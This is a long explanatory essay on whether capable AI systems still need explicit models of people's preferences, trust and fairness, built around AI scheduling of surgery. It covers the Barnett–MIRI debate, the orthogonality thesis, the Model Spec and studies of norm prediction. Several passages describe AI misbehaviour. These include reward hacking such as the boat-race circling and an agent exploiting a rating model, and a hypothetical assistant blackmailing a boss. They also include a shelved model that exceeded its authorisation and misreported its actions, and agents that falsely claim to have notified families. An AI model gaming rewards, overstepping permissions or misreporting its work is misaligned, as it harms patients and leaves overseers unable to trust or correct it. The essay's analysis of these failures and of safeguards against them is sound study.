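# Do capable AI systems still need to model people's preferences, trust and sense of fairness?

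## What does it mean for an AI system to model preferences, trust and fairness?

An AI system models people's preferences, trust and sense of fairness when it represents what the people affected by its decisions want, what they are willing to rely on and what they would accept as fair, and when that representation can change what the system does. The representation may be a written rule, a set of weights from a survey, or knowledge the system learned incidentally from a large body of text. Researchers disagree about whether a very capable system still needs a representation built on purpose, or whether it develops one as part of becoming generally competent.

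By late 2026, AI systems do a good deal of work in which people have such a stake. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, list customer service, recruitment and resource allocation among the uses, and describe systems that work as advisers, coordinators and in some cases managers. NHS England, which runs England's public health service, is expanding AI triage (sorting patients by urgency) in its app and AI note-taking for clinicians, according to GMJ News' *NHS Accelerates AI Rollout to Reduce Waiting Times and Improve Patient Care* (2026). Its plans in a leaked memo of March 2026 also covered assisted scheduling of operating theatres, according to Digital Health News' *NHS to expand AI use through federated data platform*. Such tools help to decide which citizen gets a scarce public service and when, so their use is as much a matter of public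 administration as of medicine.

### A hospital that schedules operations with AI

Suppose a public hospital hands its operating list to an AI agent, a system that can act as well as advise. Each week the agent decides who has surgery, on which day and in which theatre, and it revises the plan when an emergency comes in. The hospital is hypothetical, but *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, includes a version of this task. The agent schedules or defers each of 36 cases, giving each scheduled case a start time in one of 12 blocks of theatre time, without knowing how long operations will last or which emergencies will arrive. Hospitals have reason to want this help. *Integrated Framework for Long-term Elective Surgery Management under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that staff at a Brazilian reference hospital often needed more than two full working days to build a schedule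 in spreadsheets.

Patients waiting for surgery want more than an early date. Reindersma, van Alphen and Reckers-Droog (2026), in *Understanding citizens’ preferences for prioritising patients*, had 25 Dutch citizens think aloud while choosing between patients with breast cancer, deafness and worn knee joints. Several thought it fair to go by waiting time, but participants often prioritised patients by age, life expectancy or the gain from surgery instead, and they gave heavy weight to the severity of the condition. They also wanted clear explanations for delays, honesty about priorities and promises to be kept. Some thought an 18-month wait made a patient more deserving, while others took it as a sign that the case was not urgent and could wait a little longer.

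Hospital staff have their own concerns about scheduling. *They Are Not Going to Be Happy* (Mos, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026) reports observations at a Dutch academic hospital, where physicians give each patient an urgency score from A to K and planners then build the schedule. The physicians found the scores too crude and guarded their freedom to judge case by case. Nurses care about the rota that results from a theatre schedule. *Integrating Nurse Preferences Into AI-Based Scheduling Systems* (Renggli, Gerlach and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 Swiss nurses, supervisors and temporary staff. Eighteen of them stressed fairness and a say in the planning, and eight worried about unreliable AI and the loss of human oversight.

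Taxpayers, most of whom are not waiting for surgery, want short queues at a reasonable price. The UK government's commitments include a wait of no more than 18 weeks for 92% of patients by March 2029 and a national target of using 85% of operating theatre time, according to Parallel Parliament's *Surgery*. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, has asked whether the money for planned care goes to the right places.

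A schedule is technically optimal when no other schedule does better on the stated objective. In the benchmark task, that objective adds up the costs of opening rooms, deferring cases, running late, overtime, idle time and crowded recovery beds, with an allowance for unlucky weeks. It has no term for a patient whom the hospital has already sent home twice. A schedule could therefore be optimal by this measure and still leave that patient furious, with some justification.

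Something similar happened in Boston in 2017, when researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used an algorithm to design bus routes and school start times. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) describes the case. Under the new timetable, about 54% of students in each major racial and ethnic group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m., the slot families most wanted. Under the old one, 39% of white students started then, and they were the only group for whom that slot was the most common. But the plan also changed the start times of 84% of schools, some by two hours or more. Over 8,000 people signed a petition against it. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil-rights organisation, also opposed the plan, because poorer households would find it hardest to rearrange their days.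 Boston kept the bus routes but dropped the new start times, forgoing up to $15 million in savings.

It is unclear whether a better model of what families valued would have saved the plan. The designers could have given more weight to stability and accepted less equality, and the essay suggests that families might have chosen this if they could have tried out the model themselves. It also acknowledges that too many families might have refused the change no matter how anyone explained it.

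People may also refuse a scheduling tool without objecting to any particular schedule. In March 2026 a coalition of rights, health and patient organisations and unions urged every hospital in England to refuse the NHS's data platform because of concerns about its supplier, the American analytics company Palantir, according to The BMJ's *Coalition urges NHS organisations to refuse to use controversial tech giant’s software* (2026). NHS England and Palantir credited the platform with 100,000 extra operations. The campaign group Foxglove (2026) challenged that figure, and says in Computer Weekly's *NHS trusts operating on fewer patients with Palantir FDP, warns Foxglove* that a third of hospital trusts have performed fewer operations since adopting the scheduling tool. Because the tool's results are disputed, this case doesn't clearly show people refusing something that works.

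### The terms, and how they come apart

A stakeholder is anyone a system's decisions affect, whether or not they use the system. In the hospital, only the planners use the software, but the patient waiting at home for a call has more at stake than they do.

A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome or action above another, stated or shown by choice. A norm is a group's shared expectation about which behaviour is acceptable, for instance that staff should not repeatedly cancel the same patient. People's behaviour is an uncertain guide to the norms they hold. Mos and colleagues observed a planner who disapproved of patients who rang constantly, but said that planners often gave them earlier dates to be done with them.

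A fairness criterion is a precise test of whether a rule treats people or groups fairly. A simple example is "whoever has waited longest goes first." There are more formal criteria, some of which conflict with each other. Any claim that a rule is fair also needs to specify whom it is fair to. *Development and clinical application of an Intelligent Operating Room Scheduling System* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that satisfaction with fairness rose from 61.5% to 88.3% after a Chinese hospital introduced its scheduling software. These figures measure nurses' satisfaction with how fairly the hospital scored their performance, not whether patients got a fair place in the queue.

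Someone can prefer an outcome and still think the way it came about was unfair. A patient who phones every day and gets an earlier surgery date is presumably glad of it, but may also think that persistent phoning is a poor way to allocate surgery. People can also think a system is fairer and still dislike how it affects them. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* reports that 18 of 24 nurses credited the design of a new scheduling system with making rotas fairer, while 11 of the 24 expressed some tension over rules that overrode their own strong preferences. At least five nurses must therefore have done both.

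Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system that could fail them. Trustworthiness is the qualities that would justify relying on it. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, say that trust rests on a person's subjective estimate of how likely the system is to behave as that person would like, and that this estimate can be much lower or higher than the system merits. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand.

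In the Dutch hospital example, trust could depend on a false belief, though the planner was a person rather than an AI system. The planner found a mistake in the next day's schedule, chose a patient to postpone, and told the patient that an emergency had come up. If the patient's trust survived, it was because the patient did not know what had happened.

The fact that people use a system doesn't show that they trust it either. Yasseri and colleagues point out that employees may have to follow recommendations they distrust, and may trust a system's advice without accepting that it has any right to direct them.

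### Explicit models, implicit models and reward models

An explicit model is a deliberate, inspectable representation of what stakeholders want or expect. The Chinese hospital's software contains such a model without using any machine learning. It offers an operating room first to the individual surgeon, then to the team leader, then to the department. It scores nurses 40% on workload, 30% on attendance and 30% on how well their specialty fits the operations they attend. Six experts chose those weights, and a nurse who thinks workload counts for too much can see exactly which number to question.

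Weights can also come from the public. In *Societal Preferences For Prioritizing Patients*, Reckers-Droog, van Alphen and colleagues (2025) asked 1,046 Dutch people to choose repeatedly between hypothetical patients, and used their choices to estimate how much each consideration counted. Respondents favoured patients with breast cancer, patients in worse health before surgery, those with more to gain from it and those who had waited longer. They differed mostly in how strongly they held these preferences, and much less in which patients they favoured.

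An explicit model can still be wrong. Bhardwaj and Faraj (2025), in *A quality of mercy is not trained*, followed the development of an AI scheduling tool at a Canadian hospital. The developers included a rule that gave priority to patients whose surgery had been cancelled before, but the system counted only cancellations on the day of surgery. A clerk recalled a man who had chartered a plane to come in, lost his slot and got no priority. The rule didn't do what it was meant to do, but because it was written down, people could at least see where it went wrong.

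An implicit model is knowledge of people's expectations that a system picked up in general training, without anyone specifying it. A language model's training text will have included many complaints about cancelled operations, along with hospital policies and letters of apology. If the hospital asks the language model whose operation to postpone, it may well spare the man with the plane, although no rule mentions planes. Nobody can look up how much weight the model gave to the plane, so the hospital has to test it on many cases to find out.

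A reward model is a program trained on human judgments to score an AI system's outputs. It is used in reinforcement learning, which *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes as learning by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. In a computer game, the reward can be the score. A considerate letter to a patient has no built-in score, so developers show raters two drafts and ask which is better. From many such comparisons, the reward model learns to predict which draft people would pick, and it can then score drafts that no human has read. The system that writes the letters produces more drafts, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the system towards whatever scores well.

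The reward model is explicit in that people built it on purpose and can test its scores, but nobody can read why it gives a score the way they could read a 40% weight. It also reflects what the raters could see. This matters for the hospital when one draft admits a planning mistake and the other blames an emergency. Raters who don't know the facts may prefer the second, and the system would then learn to write the planner's excuse.

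Developers can also skip the raters and infer a reward from what people do, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. Gabriel notes that this is hard because many different rewards would explain the same behaviour. Mos and colleagues watched a planner pass over the patient at the top of the list and pick one from the middle, because 60 minutes of operating theatre time were free. A program could not tell from the record alone whether the planner was filling a gap, preferring short operations or doing someone a favour.

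### Three separate questions

Arguments about all this tend to run together three questions:

- Does the system know what people expect, in the sense that it can predict what they would want, accept or object to?
- Does it act on that knowledge?
- Who has the right to decide what it follows?

Bhardwaj and Faraj found that the design of the Canadian hospital's tool treated a patient's anxiety, readiness for surgery and disruption at home as noise, so the tool could not take them into account. Better data or a more capable model might fill this gap in knowledge, but neither would guarantee better conduct. An agent could predict with perfect accuracy that a third cancellation will outrage a patient and still cancel, because its objective counts only theatre minutes. Gabriel cites a program that was supposed to win a boat race in a computer game but instead circled endlessly, because circling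 earned more points than finishing.

Who has the right to decide is a separate question, and part of the decision is what the agent should follow. Gabriel distinguishes a person's instructions, intentions, preferences as shown by behaviour, preferences as they would be with full information, interests, and values. In the hospital, each could produce a different list for Monday morning. An agent that took "keep the theatres full" literally might fill them with quick, easy operations, but the manager who said it presumably meant to shorten the queue without stranding urgent patients. An agent that copied past behaviour would move frequent callers up. One that served patients' interests would consider their health, and one that followed a community's values might put the worst-off first. At the Canadian hospital, administrators ranked patients chiefly by waiting time, and a nurse manager asked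 whether someone who had waited almost a year should go ahead of a cancer patient. Better predictions would not settle whose view should prevail.

An AI system's authority can also change while the technology stays the same. Yasseri and colleagues imagine an AI that recommends how to divide up work. In one workplace, staff can question the recommendation and a manager decides. In another, the same recommendation is the default, and employees must justify departing from it. The system has far more influence over people's days in the second workplace, though it is no more capable.

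Writers who appear to disagree are often answering different questions from this list, and could all be right. Someone who shows that a language model accurately predicts patients' complaints has learned something about what the system knows. Someone who warns that AI systems pursue the wrong goal is talking about what they do. Gabriel argues that no amount of data about human behaviour can settle by itself what AI ought to follow, since people may be mistaken in what they do and believe. That argument is about what AI should follow and who may choose it.

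## Why might capability remove the need, and why might it not?

The argument against building a separate model of people's expectations is that a capable language model already has an implicit one, and can say what people consider kind, fair or unforgivable when asked. If its training text gives no direct answer, it can infer what a person wants from context, or ask them. A hospital that lets an AI agent schedule its operations would then have little reason to pay for surveys or have experts set weights. The hospital could tell the agent to treat patients considerately and let it work out the details.

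That conclusion also assumes that the agent will act on what it knows and that it should follow people's expectations. Most critics accept that a capable model will know a great deal about people, but dispute one of these assumptions.

### Can a model state what people value?

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, represented real progress on the problem of specifying what people want in a form that a machine could safely pursue. He was responding to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of highly capable AI and whose researchers had long stressed how hard this problem would be. Nate Soares of MIRI illustrated it in 2017 with the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, because the order left out everything else that Mickey cared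 about. Barnett observed that GPT-4, unlike the broom, generally did what people meant, and that it usually gave a reasonable answer when asked whether an outcome was good or bad.

Barnett thought GPT-4 came close to giving developers a usable way to evaluate outcomes, because it could judge a described outcome about as well as an average person. In his view, MIRI had treated the lack of such a function as a major obstacle, and should now think alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want) easier than it did before. Critics often read him as saying that MIRI had expected AI systems not to understand human values, but he explicitly denied this. His narrower claim was about whether developers could use that understanding, since a system that understands values could still lie or stay silent. He also said he wasn't claiming that GPT-4 cared about human values.

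A hospital planner could ask an AI system to rate 500 draft schedules by how much they would upset patients, without anyone first listing what upsets patients. The system's model of patients would be implicit, but staff could still compare the ratings with actual complaints.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied that he had never doubted that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, could predict what people would approve of. He thought making it prefer those things was a separate and much harder task. Another critic pointed out that a very short program could also get access to human judgment by dialing a random phone number and asking whoever answered what is good, but nobody would call that a big step towards alignment.

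Barnett's defenders had a decent answer to this. A stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the situation, whereas a language model can take in all the details and may even be the system that makes the decision. A scheduling agent could check every draft against such ratings with little computation. But someone still has to make the agent obey the ratings, and the ratings have to stay accurate when the agent searches hard for schedules that score well. Suppose the rating model gives higher scores when the hospital words its cancellation notices politely. An agent that tries a million schedules may then settle on one with terrible cancellations and politely worded notices. Soares made a similar but more general point that answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does is different from identifying things that stay worth pursuing when a powerful system optimises for them.

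One participant in the debate asked how anybody could know that a model only predicts what people prefer and doesn't prefer it too. It's hard to see what observation would settle this. Another participant, who largely shared MIRI's position, was willing to say that current models care about people's preferences in some sense. He worried about whether a far more powerful system would do so robustly, with no competing goals, in unfamiliar situations and under heavy pressure to optimise. A hospital can test a modest version of this robustness without settling what "care" means, by checking whether the agent still spares the twice-cancelled patient a third cancellation when that means losing an hour of theatre time.

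### Do intelligence and values come apart?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an agent of any intelligence could, in principle, pursue any goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. His best-known example is a superintelligence that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. If he is right, no amount of capability guarantees that a system will care about patients.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that the thesis applies to language models. The argument starts from the number of options any agent faces. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has roughly 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, and a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible versions. No computer could evaluate them all, so an intelligent system needs some way to ignore nearly everything. Finding one is known as the frame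 problem. Animals solve it with values, as when hunger or fear makes some features of the world stand out.

Heylighen argues that language models learn values together with knowledge, from the same human text. They produce plausible continuations of that text, and since people mostly write things that their readers find acceptable, those continuations tend to be decent as well as correct. A model will almost certainly complete "Killing innocent people is" with something like "wrong". If someone asks it to design a paperclip factory, it won't propose human bodies as raw material, because almost nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

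Heylighen is also sceptical of explicit models. Even with a list of 24 criteria for buying a product, a person would be unsure how to score each one, and whether safety counts one and a half times as much as sustainability or three times. People can't state most of their values because they aren't aware of using them. We would therefore expect failures like that of the Canadian scheduling tool, which overlooked the man with the chartered plane.

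This argument does not refute Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which concerns what is possible. Heylighen shows at most that one way of building AI tends to give it human values, and both claims could be true. For a hospital, a bigger problem is that plausibility rules out grotesque actions much better than ordinary bad ones. Hospitals do cancel a patient's operation for the third time, or blame an emergency for a planning mistake, as the Dutch planner did. A model that continues text plausibly could do the same. Heylighen's example of unethical help is an assistant that tries to save a user's job by digging up material to blackmail the boss. Heylighen must consider this plausible enough to worry about, since he wants guardrails (training that makes a model refuse certain actions) to prevent it.

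Developers also train models on more than text prediction. Heylighen describes reward hacking, as when the boat-race program circled for points. Rewarding an agent for full operating theatres could likewise pull it away from what it learned from text about considerate treatment. Heylighen argues that tying a model to one rigid objective would make it less flexible and therefore less intelligent. That may be true, but a hospital with a national target for theatre use might set one anyway. Heylighen accepts that people can get round guardrails, and says the remaining challenge is to ensure that language models apply the values they have learned. This is closer to Yudkowsky's position on whether a system acts on what it knows than his denial of orthogonality suggests.

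### Are reported values the right ones?

A model that accurately reports what people say they value, and acts on it, might still be following the wrong values. Another participant in the debate over Barnett's argument noticed that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett's side meant roughly what people say when asked, while MIRI meant something closer to what people would conclude after long reflection, including on arguments nobody has thought of yet. The participant thought that working out those conclusions would take as much originality as inventing new science, and that GPT-4 was far from able to do it.

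AI systems have since become much better at original work, at least in mathematics, where Heylighen notes that they have proved and disproved conjectures. It's unclear how much this tells us about moral reflection. A mathematical proof can convince people who disliked its conclusion, but an argument about who deserves surgery first has no comparable check.

In 2023, Soares proposed a test: train a model only on text from before 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it comes up with the idea of having them follow what people would want on reflection. He didn't expect the next generation of models to pass. He also thought that a machine following its own simulation of a person's reflection would do worse than one that deferred to a careful person, because small errors in the simulation would compound.

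Barnett argued that MIRI was demanding too much. Its own early examples were about machines that lacked ordinary common sense, so he thought it was unfair to demand better-than-human moral judgment once machines had acquired some common sense. This is a good reply for scheduling surgery, since hospitals already rely on ordinary judgment. But reported and considered preferences can differ in small decisions too. A patient may demand the earliest possible date and then change their mind on hearing that they'd have to recover alone. A model can learn from past complaints what patients say when they have to wait. Records of what they would have said with better information are much rarer, so the model's predictions about that are harder to check.

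### Why not infer what people want, or ask them?

A capable agent doesn't need to know everyone's preferences in advance if it can find them out as it works. For example, it could message a patient to ask whether they would take a Thursday appointment at two days' notice. An agent can also learn much of what people say algorithms can't know by asking. *Why Supply Chains Still Need Humans in the AI Era* (Hosseini Dolatabad) describes shop managers who adjust mathematically optimal staff rotas because they know which employees work well together, who is unreliable and when the shop gets busy. Their changes often improve results. Hosseini Dolatabad takes this as evidence that human judgment remains indispensable, but it could equally be a reason for the software to ask the manager.

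But asking works best with whoever is using the system. In a hospital, the agent talks to a planner, not to the patient who is about to lose a slot or to the taxpayer. Its context is also skewed towards the planner, since it may include months of the planner's messages but only a line or two about the patient's circumstances at home. The agent could contact patients, but someone has to decide that it should, which patients to ask and what to do when they all want the same morning. The hospital would be building part of an explicit model by making those decisions.

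Better predictions don't remove the need to limit how far an agent acts on its guesses. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, warns against following instructions only literally, and also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). In its example, a user is about to send an angry email. The model may suggest that the user could regret it, but a guess that the user will later change their mind doesn't entitle the model to act as if they already had. Similarly, a hospital could reasonably require its agent to ask a patient about a later date, even if the agent were nearly certain that the patient would accept it on reflection.

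### Can any fixed description of values keep up?

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that every fixed representation of human values will eventually fail a sufficiently capable and autonomous system, whether the representation is a reward model, a written set of principles or something else. The argument combines three philosophical problems:

- Facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose, which is also Gabriel's point.
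- Some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure, so no single scoring rule can represent them all.
- A system that operates widely changes the world that its values were written for.

Spizzirri illustrates the last of these with an example about consent, in which developers train an assistant to get a user's explicit approval before it does anything important. Over time, the assistant builds so much rapport with users that they approve things they would once have refused. It still gets explicit approval, but that no longer guarantees an independent choice, a distinction nobody drew when writing the rule. Similarly, hospital patients might learn that an agent gives earlier dates to people who sound distressed. Patients could then sound distressed to get an earlier date, and a rule meant to protect the most anxious patients would start to favour the most persuasive ones.

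Spizzirri argues that remedies for each problem make another one worse. A designer who can't find a common measure for several objectives might keep them separate, but the system still has to choose one action, and the objectives may change their meaning as it operates. Spizzirri attributes the trouble to "closure", the point at which a specification stops responding to the process it governs. In Spizzirri's view, regular retraining doesn't solve this, because it only replaces one snapshot with a newer one, and the new data are still expressed in the old concepts.

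The second half of that reply seems too strong. People coin new concepts when they run into new problems, and later training text will contain them. A model trained after people start complaining about manipulated consent could learn what they mean by it. The first half is true between updates, but how much it matters depends on the job. A schedule that relies on slightly outdated values for three months may be tolerable. Spizzirri similarly grants that a closed specification is often adequate for tools that do a bounded task under outside monitoring, and becomes dangerous mainly in autonomous systems. Spizzirri also admits to having no test yet to distinguish a system that responds to moral reasons from one that imitates doing so.

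None of this is a reason to drop explicit models. A language model that its developers froze after training is also closed, whatever it learned from its training data. When principles such as "be helpful" and "be harmless" conflict, training determines how the network balances them. Spizzirri considers this worse than a stated weighting because even the designers can't see the balance.

### Does greater autonomy call for more structure?

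A separate argument that capability is not enough comes from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and allocation. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) argue that the more freedom an AI system has to act, the more formal structure it needs, which they call the autonomy paradox.

They argue that language models can produce plausible plans that aren't feasible, such as a schedule that puts one surgeon in two theatres at once. Telling the model not to do this doesn't guarantee that it won't, and penalising the mistake in training makes it rarer but still possible. A model that performs well on average can also fail disastrously in rare cases. Hospitals run near capacity, so slightly more patients, or slightly sicker ones, can make queues grow rapidly.

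Dai and colleagues therefore want separate safeguards around the model. At moderate levels of autonomy, a learned component proposes a plan, and optimisation software checks it against hard limits and repairs it if necessary. Monitoring then looks for warning signs, such as queues becoming unstable. A serious breach restricts what the system may do, and if the danger persists, a human has to authorise further action. At high levels of autonomy, the experts' main job becomes writing the rules agents operate under. Dai and colleagues consider a second AI model a weak safeguard because it often shares the first one's data and blind spots.

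Their paper proposes a design and reports no new trial of such a system, but it cites some relevant experiments. In a simulated supply chain called the Beer Game, teams of AI agents built on leading models had lower total costs than human teams. Dai and colleagues attribute the gains less to the models' free reasoning than to explicit objectives, information-sharing rules and hard limits such as budget caps, which stopped panic ordering. This suggests that capable agents still benefit from structure, at least in a game with a clear measure of cost.

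Dai and colleagues' case for hard guarantees mostly concerns structural constraints, such as capacity, rather than semantic ones, among which they list preferences and fairness criteria. But they also say that organisations increasingly turn fairness requirements in hiring and credit into mathematical constraints. A hospital could do the same by requiring a manager's approval for any third cancellation. Software can easily check that rule, and the rule works whether or not the agent understands why a third cancellation is so upsetting.

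A related argument is that optimisers can't set their own objectives. Hosseini Dolatabad gives the example of fast fashion, where better forecasts and quicker responses leave shops with fewer unsold clothes. But to react quickly, firms may keep more fabric and half-finished stock on hand, and waste more of it earlier in the supply chain. An algorithm that maximises only speed and profit doesn't take this waste into account, so managers who want less waste overall have to include it in the objective.

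Hosseini Dolatabad claims that AI "cannot decide what should truly matter". This is true of a conventional solver, which is built to optimize the objective it is given. It is less obviously true of a language model, which can draft an objective for a surgical schedule and might well include a term for repeated cancellations without anyone suggesting it. But the hospital isn't obliged to adopt the draft. The claim conflates ability with authority. Better models may become able to decide what matters, but they don't gain the authority to do so by improving.

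The claims of Dai and colleagues also need sorting in this way. They say their diagnosis is about current generative AI, but they also conclude that scale alone won't solve many of the central questions. Infeasible schedules look like a problem with current systems. A better agent could write its own optimisation program, run it and fix whatever went wrong, so the structure would still be there but the agent would have built it. Dai and colleagues cite research on agents that use a solver's error reports to repair their models.

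The need for records and limits that outsiders can inspect is more likely to last. Dai and colleagues compare AI agents to trading algorithms, and say that financial markets became resilient through risk limits and circuit breakers, which halt trading in a crisis, rather than through smarter algorithms. A patient who wants to know why someone else went first needs an answer that doesn't depend on trusting the agent's own explanation. This would be true however capable the agent was, and it would matter more as hospitals let agents make more decisions.

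### Two decisions at OpenAI

In March 2026, OpenAI argued in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* that as AI becomes more capable and widely used, people need a clear public framework for its behaviour. The company's revision of the Model Spec on 29 October appeared to put more weight on judgment. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI said that models that take more consequential actions need to understand human intentions and values so that they can handle situations their instructions don't cover. The new version rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It drops much of the old guidance on style.

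OpenAI's cuts to its Model Spec could support the view that capability removes the need for explicit models, since the company has apparently decided that its AI models no longer need so many detailed instructions. But the cuts were mostly about style, and other parts of the document grew. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists new guidance on context, oversight, human agency and social norms. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found that the absolute prohibitions hadn't changed and that the order of authority was fundamentally the same. He judged the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. He also disputed that the cuts were all about style, since they included passages about loving humanity and being curious.

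The Spec is itself a fairly long, explicit model of what people expect from AI. It also sets out who decides: OpenAI writes it and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within what both allow. A patient on a waiting list has no place in that order unless they are the user. But under the Spec's value of care, the model should consider the circumstances of everyone affected and follow relevant social and professional norms, so the patient's interests still count.

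The revision also doesn't show that models have the judgment it calls for. It describes what OpenAI wants, and OpenAI acknowledges that current models don't yet fully meet that standard, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), citing Reuters. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. That's a weakness in a document that relies on judgment, because models would need the most help with hard cases.

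A month earlier, OpenAI had decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was due to launch in October and to do more complex tasks with less human help, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and whether it properly reported its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

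This is decent evidence that conduct doesn't automatically improve with capability. A model meant for harder and more independent work behaved worse in two respects that matter a great deal for such work. In a hospital, the equivalent would be an agent that moves patients it isn't allowed to move, or tells the planner it notified a family when it hadn't. But this is only one model and two evaluations, and other models may improve on both counts as they become more capable.

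It is also unclear why the model fell short in this case. It may have correctly predicted what its users expected and done something else, or it may have misjudged what it was allowed to do. Only the first explanation would support Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting what people want and preferring it. A richer model of people's preferences might not have fixed either problem, since it is already obvious that people want an agent to stay within its permissions and report truthfully.

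An explicit model of what people expect did matter for evaluating the AI, whatever part it had played in training. To run those evaluations, people at OpenAI had to decide in advance what counted as exceeding permission and what counted as an honest report, and then build tests for both. Asking the AI how it had behaved would have been a poor substitute, because it had got worse at reporting its own actions.

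## How well do current models know a society's norms?

Barnett and his critics mostly agreed that a capable language model knows what people approve of, but disagreed about what follows from that. Researchers can measure how much a model knows by asking a large group of people how acceptable various kinds of behaviour are, having the model predict their answers, and comparing the two. Current models predict these judgments very well for everyday behaviour in the United States, but are much worse at predicting how one society differs from another. Even if a model knew exactly what people expect from each other, that would not fully determine what they expect from a machine.

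### Everyday norms in the United States

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as flirting at a job interview or playing cards in church. A group of Americans, coincidentally also 555, had each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked GPT-4.5 five times to estimate the average American rating for every scenario, and averaged its answers.

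GPT-4.5 missed the average rating by 0.68 points on a typical scenario, and none of the 555 participants came as close. Unlike the participants, the model could use decimals, but it still came closer than 553 of them when its estimates were rounded to whole numbers. Three later models did nearly as well. With rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to the average than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%.

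The comparison is uneven because the researchers asked the model to predict the average rating but asked the participants for their own ratings. Suppose ten people rate singing on a bus, and five say 3 while the other five say 7. The average is 5, so each person misses it by 2 points, and a model that answers 5 beats all ten, even though nobody gave that rating. The participants miss the average because they disagree with each other, not because they have misunderstood anything.

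Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate a behaviour's appropriateness are reporting what society accepts more than their personal preference, so the participants were also estimating the shared standard. Häggström (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, even thinks the contest favoured the humans, because what people typically say defines the right answers. The defence has some merit, since a person who loves singing on buses may still admit that it's frowned upon. But people presumably mix in some of their own opinion, and this scoring method counts that against them. A cleaner test would ask people to predict the average too, which the researchers suggest for future work. The study shows that these models predict the American average very well, but not that they do so better than a person who was trying to guess it.

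The models also tended to make the same mistakes. When one rated a scenario too high, the others often did too, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Americans rated reading in church about 6.5 out of 9, while GPT-4.5 rated it 2.7. Claude and Gemini also rated it too low, though GPT-5 rated it too high. The researchers suspect that people pictured hymns and scripture, while the models treated reading as a solitary activity that might disturb the service. All four models were too strict about mumbling in a cinema, which is the politest way to talk there even though mumbling is usually a bit rude. They were also too relaxed about kissing in a cinema, possibly because books and films give it so much attention.

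Some of these errors may come from the short descriptions. "Read in church" doesn't specify what the person is reading, and an agent at work would often have that detail. The overlap in errors still makes one model less useful for checking another. A hospital that asked a second model whether a cancellation letter was considerate might get the same wrong answer twice. Dai and colleagues saw this weakness in using a second model as a safeguard.

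### How ninety societies differ

The same research group then tested whether models know how norms vary between societies. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated scenarios from −2.5 to +2.5. The 150 scenarios combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations. The study asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict each society's average rating of each scenario.

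Within a single society, the models were still good at telling more acceptable behaviour from less acceptable behaviour, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. But a model could do fairly well on this measure by applying one set of norms to the whole world, because some behaviour is more acceptable than other behaviour almost everywhere. For each scenario, the researchers therefore compared the 90 predictions with the 90 survey averages to see whether the predicted differences between societies were the right size and whether the models correctly identified the stricter societies.

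A made-up example with three societies and two models shows how these come apart:

| | Survey | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society 1 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Society 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Society 3 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Spread, as a share of the survey's | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with the survey | | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Both models show the differences between the societies at half their true size, which the researchers call compression. Model A ranks the societies in the right order, so a user who knew about the compression could recover the true differences by doubling the model's. Model B reverses the order of the first two societies, and scaling up its differences would not correct that error.

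The real models had both problems. Their spread averaged between 0.43 and 0.49 of the survey's, so they understated the differences between societies by more than half. Correcting for random noise in the survey raised this only to between 0.47 and 0.54. Their average correlations across societies ranged from 0.23 to 0.33, well below Model B's 0.5, and correcting for noise raised these only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

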